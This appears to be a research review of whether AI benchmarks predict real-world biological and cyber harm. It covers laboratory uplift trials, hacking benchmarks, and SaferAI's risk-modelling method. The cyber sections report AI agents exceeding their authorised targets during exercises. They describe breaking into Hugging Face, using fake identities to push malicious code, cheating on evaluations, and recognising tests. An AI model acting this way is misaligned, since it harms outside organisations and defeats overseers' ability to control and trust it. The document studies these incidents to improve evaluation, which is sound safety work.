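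In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They say a novice can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to carry out a protocol in order and on time in weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They accept that diagnosing such failures is a real barrier, but think the simplest route to misuse requires mainly the basic skills, which students and amateurs routinely acquire.

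Some of the evidence that Jia and colleagues cite, such as the number of biology degrees awarded each year, shows only that people can learn these skills with help, because most students have teachers. The trial is a better test because its participants had no teachers. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But only five of the group's 76 members completed all three core tasks in eight weeks.

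The clearest sign that the models helped was in cell culture, which depends heavily on manual skill and visual judgement. There was no sign of higher completion in DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty could have been solved on a computer. These results also fit poorly with the idea that models help with thinking but not with manual work. A likely reason for the difference is that cell culture follows a standard routine, for which participants could get usable step-by-step instructions, whereas DNA assembly required the models to analyse particular sequences correctly. A lack of tacit skill probably did limit the novices, but in 2025 the models' mistakes limited them as well. A later model could stop making those mistakes even if novices still lacked the tacit skill.

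The virology quiz mostly tests troubleshooting, which is towards the difficult end of the scale that Jia and colleagues describe. If they are right about the simplest route, a model could do well on the quiz and still give little help to a novice who is struggling with a basic plan. The quiz would be more relevant to someone with laboratory training who gets stuck.

### What each method would have predicted

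A fixed threshold on the virology quiz would have flagged the models in the trial if it had been set near the experts' score, or at the 15 percent that xAI once gave as an example. As a forecast that many more novices would complete the core tasks, that flag would have been a false alarm. A threshold of 50 percent would not have flagged o3, which scored 43.8 percent, and would look correct in hindsight. But the quiz itself gives no reason to prefer 50 percent to 15, and choosing 50 now would mean fitting a rule to a single result. A flag also doesn't specify whether to expect an improvement of 1.4 times or five times, so the trial can't show how far off it was.

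The study by Zhang and colleagues is the closest thing to a tailored text-based suite for the same generation of models. If its overall effect had carried over to the laboratory, the success rate would have risen from 6.6 percent in the internet group to about 22 percent in the group with models, or about 17 of 77 people. The actual number was four. Zhang and colleagues did not offer their result as a forecast of laboratory work, and they call the question of how it transfers urgent and open, but a forecast based on it would have been far too high. The long-form virology task would have given the right forecast, though possibly only because the novices in that task already had the key paper.

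Explicit forecasts were also too high, but by less. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's main result.

| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
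| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual rates, and the virologists were furthest away. But the virologists' medians imply the smallest benefit from AI, a factor of about 1.3, compared with about 2 for the superforecasters. The virologists seem to have misjudged how hard the work is for a beginner more than how much a model would help. This may be chance, since there were only 17 virologists and their opinions varied so much.

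A better text-based suite might have predicted how novices would do at DNA assembly, because testers could have found the bad advice about fragments without a laboratory. They would have had to ask the models questions as novices ask them, with details missing. But a test on the same subject as a laboratory step can still be a misleading guide to how novices will handle that step. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one computer-based task also involved DNA fragments, and people with models scored 77.8 percent against 16.7 percent for those without. Those participants had programming experience and a self-contained problem.

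None of this measures how well biology scores predict what novices can do in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues chose models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including the virology quiz, so the trial has no low-scoring models for comparison. Models with higher scores might still give novices more uplift, even though this generation of high-scoring models gave little. To find out, researchers would need several trials with models of different scores.

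METR (2026), an essay by one of the trial's authors, proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers run on every release. The trial cost $1.9 million, against an estimated $0.4 million for creating the virology quiz. Four people worked on it for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money. The essay also warns that a trial can underestimate a model because participants may use it badly. In this trial, 40 percent of the group with models never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped.

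### Newer models and developers' decisions

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found in the 2025 conversations, and that the newer models handle poorly written questions much better. If they are right, a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. But these findings are about the models' advice, and nobody has yet shown how much more novices would achieve with it.

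Other tests suggest that the newer models still have trouble with less routine decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects, up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria for a good choice. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they had failed to use. The benchmark, built by the researchers' own company, has only 20 tasks, and each agent tried each task once. It also tests research judgement, which a novice following an established method may not need. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test closer to routine work, with 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data. OpenAI says it built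 the test because existing benchmarks often use images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

Developers have had to make decisions before this evidence was complete. Hindustan Times reports that results on the virology quiz influenced recent decisions to add safeguards. Anthropic's stricter designation for Claude Opus 4 drew on its own trials with novices. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached the company's CB-2 threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

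Neither uplift study can confirm or refute that judgement, because both tested novices working alone on known methods. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the team is attempting something new. Developers therefore have even less laboratory evidence to check scores against for the most capable attackers than for novices.

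No randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7 percent of people with access to models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11 percent in 2030. They predicted this before Rodriguez and colleagues published their findings about bad advice. If the forecasters are right, a repeat with 150 people would again produce only a few successes, and researchers would need a much larger trial or easier tasks to tell a modest benefit from none.

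## Do cyber test results predict real intrusions?

AI models have already broken into real computer systems, so in cybersecurity, unlike biology, researchers can compare test results with actual events. The comparison is difficult because most of the known break-ins happened during tests, with the usual safeguards switched off, and some of the models had no published scores at the time.

### Short puzzles

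Hacking tests differ mainly in how much of an attack they cover. The shortest are puzzles like those in Cybench, where a model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden text. In other benchmarks, the model is given a description of a known flaw in real software and has to write an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of the flaw. A real attacker also has to find a flaw and then move from one machine to the next.

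Leading models can now solve nearly all the public puzzles. Failure First, an outside analysis of Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 100 percent on Cybench. On CyberGym, where models use descriptions of 1,507 past flaws to crash programs, it scored 83 percent, against 67 for Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated too. The instructions don't make clear that a model must use only the flaw described, and leading models cause a crash at least 95 percent of the time when any flaw counts. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, co-founder of a company that tests security with AI, as saying that his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He may have a commercial reason to talk down free benchmarks, but the published scores are mostly consistent with his claim.

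Replacement benchmarks also saturate quickly. In June 2026, Epoch AI still counted ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine, as unsaturated. By 1 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on it.

AISI keeps its own puzzles private and grades them by difficulty. No model could solve the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* put Mythos Preview's success rate on these at 73 percent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives it 68.6 percent in a later comparison, just behind GPT-5.5 at 71.4. The puzzles no longer separated the two models, since which one leads depends on which figure is used for Mythos Preview. On harder tests of writing exploits, however, Epoch AI found Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5.

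### Longer tasks

A second approach is to track the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

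The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, but within three months it proved too slow. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models had already saturated them. For most of the suite, AISI relies on experts' guesses about how long a task takes instead of timing someone doing it. AISI presents the trend as a description of past results, not a forecast. The trend can show that the danger is growing quickly, but a defender would also want to know what kind of network a model can break into.

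### A simulated company network

AISI built a range, or simulated network, called "The Last Ones" to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

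Mythos Preview's higher average came largely from the three attempts that completed all 32 steps. Since all ten attempts averaged 22 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, not much further than Opus 4.6 got. Those seven mostly got stuck in the same way as the older model.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. In a long chain of steps, a small gain in reliability could produce a jump of that size. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, the two results would correspond to success rates per step of roughly 96 and 98 percent:

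0.963³² ≈ 0.30 and 0.984³² ≈ 0.60

The jump could also be luck. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45 percent, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Better evidence of improvement comes from AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it.

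Both ranges are easier than many real networks. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, suggests that this gap matters. It compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent on long attack scenarios, but only from 51 to 52 percent on short tests of evasion. The evasion result rests on few tasks, since the whole set of short tests has only 22 challenges. But if models are getting better at attacking faster than at staying hidden, results from a range without defenders will overstate their progress against real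 companies.

### Real software and real flaws

Irregular also tests models on current commercial software and hardware with no planted weakness. Astra solved 86 of these 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group, "Elite", and Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Irregular sorts these challenges by predicted difficulty. Sol solved 14 percent of the easy challenges, 15 percent of the medium and 17 percent of the hard. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, but it did better on the hard ones (39 percent) than on the medium ones (30 percent). Apart from the Elite group, the predictions were a poor guide to what these models would find difficult. That is a problem if experts are to judge from a model's failed tasks which attacks it cannot carry out.

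Another check is whether high-scoring models find more flaws in real software. Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview was meant to help organisations repair their software. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations disclosed 142 percent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. The increase is consistent with the model's high scores, but the programme also included up to $100 million in free use of the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if they had been used as heavily. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that weren't real. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, so they are a poor basis for predicting how many it will find.

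Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This is weak evidence that the scores were a false alarm. The benchmarks were too close to saturation to show how far apart the models were, and the absence of a catastrophe doesn't rule out smaller attacks that nobody traced to the model.

### Looking back at the known events

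In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. According to Paubox, an email security company, the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored.

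Anthropic has described four more breaches, all during hacking exercises built by one outside supplier. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. OpenAI (2026) reports a similar breach by one of its models in exercises run by Irregular, and says other developers had related incidents in the same test environment. Google and Meta also disclosed breaches during tests in 2026.

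The table shows what was known about each model before its breach. Anthropic runs these exercises before release, when a model has no published scores, so the entries for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are their predecessors' scores. The exact dates of those two breaches are unknown, and a few of the scores may date from slightly after them.

| Event and model | Standard score | Tailored finding | Developer's risk level | Warning? |
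|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, reported November 2025: Claude, version unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Breach in a test, January 2026: early Opus 4.6 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Breach in a test: Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6: 67% on CyberGym | Opus 4.6: 16 of 32 steps on AISI's range | Unknown | Of ability, in part. Of the behaviour, no |
| Breach in a test: Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview: 100% on Cybench | Mythos Preview: finished AISI's range in 3 of 10 attempts, later 6 | Unknown, but Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview | Of ability, from both methods. Of the behaviour, no |
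| Breach in a test: Anthropic research model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Of the behaviour, no |
| Hugging Face, July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Unknown | Unknown | Sol: below "Critical", probably "High". Other model: unknown | Of ability, from the risk level. Of the behaviour, unknown |
| Breach in a test: Google, model unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Breach in a test: Meta, model unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

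Mythos 5 has the fullest record. A Cybench cut-off and AISI's simulated network would both have indicated that a model of this family could break into systems, but not that it would attack outsiders during an exercise. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of anything this severe, although earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour.

The espionage campaign is the only event in the table in which people deliberately misused a commercial product, the main kind of harm developers' thresholds are meant to prevent. It is also the event for which the table has the least information. Without the version of Claude and its scores, nobody can say whether a benchmark or a tailored suite would have predicted the campaign better.

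Low scores might have been misleading as well. Irregular's long attack scenarios are among the harder tests, and Epoch AI lists scores of zero on them for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. It is unknown whether these models were involved in the two companies' breaches. If they were, a model that scored zero on a tailored suite later carried out a real intrusion. That would not be very surprising, because testers choose difficult targets to tell strong models apart, while a stray agent or a criminal needs only one easy target. In the breach that OpenAI describes, the model appears to have exploited a basic weakness in a real website whose name happened to match the fictional target's.

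### Cases where nothing went wrong

The table contains only events in which something went wrong, so it can show dangerous models that a test missed but not safe models that it flagged. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both finished AISI's simulated attack, so a rule that flagged every model able to do so would have flagged them, but neither is known to have taken part in any event in the table. To count false alarms, a researcher would need a list of all the models that reached each score, including those that caused no trouble.

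Anthropic looked for further cases by searching about 481 million records of its models' work and having Claude review 9.2 million of them. It found nothing else as serious as the four breaches, which involved seven runs in total. Seven in 481 million is not a useful estimate of the risk, because much of the work it searched had nothing to do with hacking.

An incident at AISI gives a better denominator. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A volunteer maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting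 harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About 21 percent of the Mythos 5 runs went wrong, compared with 3 percent for Sol. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used the accounts it had created. In Sol's single bad run, the agent reused an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public view. Some faulty instructions also led agents to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, but in other runs agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

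### Ability and tendency

Most hacking tests give a model a target and measure whether its attack succeeds. In AISI's incident, the models attacked targets nobody had given them. A capability score alone can't predict this, since two models may be equally able to break into a network but differ in whether they will do so without permission.

Anthropic changed its explanation for its breaches after rerunning the models from various points in the records. It had first said that the breaches were mostly operational failures and that the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. If that were right, no test of the models could have been expected to predict the breaches, and the remedy would be better-isolated test environments. In the reruns, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5's behaviour hardly changed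 when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes Mythos 5's reasoning as biased towards whatever let it continue.

It then built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted targets, and counted how often each model did something severely harmful.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
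|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% |

These results do not track the models' ability. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 the most capable of the models it compared, yet its rate is less than half that of Mythos 5. In a separate simulation modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic made the attack easy so that the result would depend on willingness rather than skill. Ordinary Opus 4.8 never carried out the attack, but a version that researchers had trained to exploit loopholes in its tasks did so in 38 percent of runs.

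Mythos 5 never carried out that attack either. A developer that had run only the Hugging Face simulation would have cleared Mythos 5, even though it did worst in the other simulation and had already broken into a real company's database. Testing what a model tends to do is therefore no more reliable than testing what it can do, unless the testers happen to pick the right situation. Before the breaches, Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

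OpenAI's tests had a similar problem. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tempting models to attack the systems around a very hard exercise instead of solving it. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. In another OpenAI test, cited by the security firm Socket in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol exceeded its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did.

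Four weeks later, AISI's tests ranked Astra as more dangerous than Sol, the reverse of OpenAI's result. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in a full simulation, with OpenAI's misuse filters off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on software suppliers outside the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. AISI's summary is that Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both rankings can be right, because the tests gave the models different opportunities for unauthorised attacks. OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face attack, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of unauthorised attack without avoiding others. Greater skill could also explain part of AISI's result, since the figures count completed attacks and a less able model might try and fail.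 In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

These percentages don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic's automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. Models' ability to recognise tests is therefore an even bigger problem here than in tests of ability. The developers also say that the safeguards on their commercial products would have stopped the main incidents. Anthropic tested this on three of its breaches and found that the misuse filters from its newer models would have blocked all three.

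The closest thing to an early warning came from reading what models did during tests. On 21 July 2026, four days before the misbehaviour in its own exercise began, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The scores alone would not have revealed this and could have misled readers, because successful cheating can raise a score.

### OpenAI's move from "High" to "Critical"

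OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability by levels defined in words. In February, its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated that model as "High", making it the first launched model to receive this rating. The card called the step a precaution, which can rest on thinner evidence than a finding. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's system cards report results from difficult puzzles, vulnerable websites and 15 simulated networks, so the company had both standard and more realistic tests to draw on. How much weight it gave to each in February is unknown.

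The next step took about seven months. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical". On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that the model might have reached that level. OpenAI designated Astra "Critical" on 1 September.

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

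OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a standard benchmark. Astra's perfect score was weak evidence of its ability because the software flaws in it were already public, and the model might have seen them in training. OpenAI therefore collected 20 flaws disclosed more recently in the same browser component. Astra succeeded on these far more often than Sol did, and it also used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

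The tailored tests were more relevant evidence because, like the definition, they involved unknown flaws and protected targets. Someone still had to decide whether the results amounted to "many" critical systems. Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target and might have judged this differently, though its targets were different and its tests may have elicited less capability.

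A model can take part in a real intrusion without reaching OpenAI's Critical level. Sol helped to break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI has never rated it Critical. The definition of Critical is about well-protected systems, so it is little help in judging how much damage a less able model could do to poorly protected ones.

The designation also has a downside if it turns out to be a false alarm. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and added monitoring for everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned these safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

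## How is a test score turned into an estimate of harm?

OpenAI's labels "High" and "Critical" rank models by danger, but neither gives the likelihood or amount of damage. Someone deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost, or whether hacking deserves more attention than biology, needs both. A risk model is meant to provide them by estimating each step between a test result and harm.

SaferAI, a research organisation, has developed a detailed method for turning test scores into estimates of harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe it for several kinds of serious risk in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, but have applied it in depth only to cyberattacks.

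### The formula and the six steps

For each type of attack, the method calculates

expected harm per year = N × A × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × D

N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, and D is the average damage from a successful attack. Each p is the probability that one step of the attack succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

The researchers get to this figure in six steps:

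1. They choose which attacks to model by combining types of attacker, target and method. Their cyber categories give 560 combinations, so they keep only a few that are plausible, common or likely to change with AI.
2. They break each attack into the factors in the formula.
3. They estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using statistics, incident reports and expert review.
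4. They pick a benchmark that is relevant to each factor.
5. They ask experts how the factor would change if attackers had a model that could reliably solve a particular benchmark task and everything easier, but usually failed at anything harder.
6. They combine the answers by *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert considers plausible, multiplies the values and repeats this many times, so the result is a range of possible harm.

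An attacker can complete some steps by more than one route. If two independent ways into a network have 20 and 30 percent chances of working, an attacker who can try both gets in 44 percent of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.7).

The test score comes in at the fifth step, where experts judge its effect because no data link a benchmark score to the number of criminals or to their success rate. SaferAI's method therefore combines standard evidence with human judgement, but it divides the judgement into small questions and records each answer.

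The method could also use tailored evidence, such as uplift studies and attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour. Murray and colleagues consider these the most comprehensive sources, but they chose benchmarks because benchmarks are cheap and apply to many models, whereas a study of one model soon goes out of date.

### A pilot with Cybench

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the fifth step on a single factor. In their scenario, a criminal group uses targeted phishing emails to get into a large American company's systems, installs malware, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group would succeed in developing and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put that chance at 25 percent without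 AI.

The workshop took place online and lasted two hours. The experts considered five Cybench tasks of rising difficulty, with 15 minutes for each. In that time they read a description, gave an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups and revised it. Of the 20 people invited, seven answered throughout. The researchers excluded two of the seven, who turned out to have misread the question. These are the final answers of the other five, in percent:

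| Hardest task the model can solve | Time taken by the fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28, 28, 28 | 25.5, 25.5 |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45, 35, 45 | 27, 28 |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 60, 55, 60 | 33, 33 |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 |

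Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 30 to 35 percent chance of success with the models of the time, and 40 to 65 percent with a model that saturates Cybench. For the hardest task, two experts said 38 percent and the other three said 70 or 75, so the average of 58 percent isn't close to any expert's answer.

The two groups disagreed about what a Cybench score means for real-world harm, and testing models on more puzzles wouldn't settle the disagreement. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model able to solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B replied, in effect, that real malware involves many connected problems rather than isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get the best results from a model.

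The spread may also understate the uncertainty, because the experts influenced one another. On the fourth task, one member of group A first answered 40 percent, then moved to 55 after talking with colleagues who had said 55 and 60. The two members of group B ended with the same estimate as each other on each of the last three tasks. The five answers may therefore reflect little more than two independent opinions. Some participants also said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had nudged their estimates upwards.

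Claude Mythos Preview saturated Cybench, so the range of 40 to 65 percent applies to a real model, and the same range would apply to any stronger one. No published study appears to have measured whether criminals with such a model succeed at this step more often.

### A worked estimate

Putting the malware percentages into the formula shows how much they matter. All the other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 20 percent chance of getting in by phishing, a 25 percent chance of then succeeding with the malware, and a 40 percent chance of then achieving its aim. Each attempt that achieves its aim costs the victim $5 million.

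10 × 20 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 × $5 million = $20 million a year

Of the 200 attempts, 2 percent succeed, which makes four successful attacks. The next table changes only the malware step.

| Chance of success with the malware | Where the figure comes from | Successful attacks a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Baseline without AI | 4 | $20 million |
| 35% | Upper estimate for models of the time | 5.6 | $28 million |
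| 38% | Lowest answer for the hardest task | 6.1 | $30 million |
| 65% | Upper estimate for a model that saturates Cybench | 10.4 | $52 million |
| 75% | Highest answer for the hardest task | 12 | $60 million |

Even perfect malware could only raise the damage to $80 million, because a probability can't go above 1. A benchmark that covers one step can therefore reveal only a limited amount of extra harm. Larger increases come from several changes at once. If the same model also doubled the number of attempts and the success rate of phishing, expected damage would be $208 million, more than ten times the baseline. No single factor would have risen by more than 2.6 times, so three separate cut-offs, each set at a fivefold increase, would not detect the change.

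Experts in the pilot were also told to assume that the criminals could use the model's full ability. Safeguards would reduce the estimate. If only half the attempts had full use of the model and the rest had the baseline chance of success, the average chance of success at the malware step would be 45 percent instead of 65, and expected damage would be $36 million.

### How errors grow

Multiplying six numbers also multiplies their errors. Suppose each number in the example could be too high or too low by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the typical error in the result is a factor of a little over 5:

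2^√6 ≈ 5.5

(The square root appears because independent errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle.) If all six errors go in the same direction, nothing cancels out:

2⁶ = 64

An estimate of $20 million would then mean a range of about $4 million to $110 million in the first case, and about $300,000 to $1.3 billion in the second.

Errors in a risk model are quite likely to be correlated. An expert who overrates AI will probably overrate its effect on every step, and estimates of several factors may rely on the same benchmark score. Murray and colleagues warn that poor elicitation would be a particularly serious shared error. If testers failed to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model was sandbagging, every estimate based on its scores would be too low. The risk model can't correct errors from a bad test and may amplify them.

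Damage is also hard to estimate because a few disasters can account for much of the total. Suppose 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $401 million. The average is $5 million, but an expert who thinks of a typical attack would say $1 million, and the estimate for the whole year would fall from $20 million to $4 million. SaferAI's method asks experts for a best guess and a range around it. The researchers accept that this will probably underestimate harm in such cases, and they recommend modelling disasters separately.

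A comparison between two estimates is more reliable than either estimate alone. In the worked example, raising the malware step from 25 to 65 percent multiplies the estimated damage by 2.6 regardless of the number of groups or the cost of an attack, so errors in those figures cancel out. This helps a company compare two models, but it is less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether the damage will exceed a dollar limit.

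### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the whole method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They divided the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 tactics. They linked the factors to Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

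In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and the increase was largest for amateur phishing. Estimated harm was higher still for an AI that saturated both benchmarks. AI raised the number of attackers in some scenarios and the success rate or the damage in others, which is a reason to doubt that any one test could represent cyber risk as a whole.

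Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 experts and nine agreed. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates, for ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For the other eight attacks, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give estimates as five imaginary security specialists.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compounded, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

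It isn't clear which estimate is closer to the truth. The human experts know the field, but the forecasters in the laboratory trial also had expertise, and most expected AI to help far more than it did. Some of the human answers were odd. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable model, even though they were told in the prompt that it could do everything the weaker one could.

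Estimated harm fell with the AI of 2025 in two of the nine results, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, but these decreases look more like artefacts than findings. The simulated experts' explanations included the possibility that AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, and small decreases in several factors had a large combined effect. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts had often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one. A range with a long upper tail has a high average, so cutting off the tail lowers the expected harm even if the typical value stays the same. Part of the apparent benefit to defenders came from this change in how uncertainty was represented.

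### What has been checked

SaferAI has tested parts of the method. In one check, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 baseline probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all 12 to an expert reviewer. He objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can spot a wrong baseline figure, though only one was tested. The result has little bearing on the estimates for AI, because a reviewer has no agreed right answer to compare them with.

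Murray and colleagues also checked that the simulated experts could tell hard Cybench tasks from easy ones and generally predicted more harm from more capable models. The simulated experts' reasoning resembled that of one of two groups of human experts, apparently the more cautious one. These tests show that the simulated experts are fairly consistent, but the researchers acknowledge that two sets of experts can agree and both be wrong.

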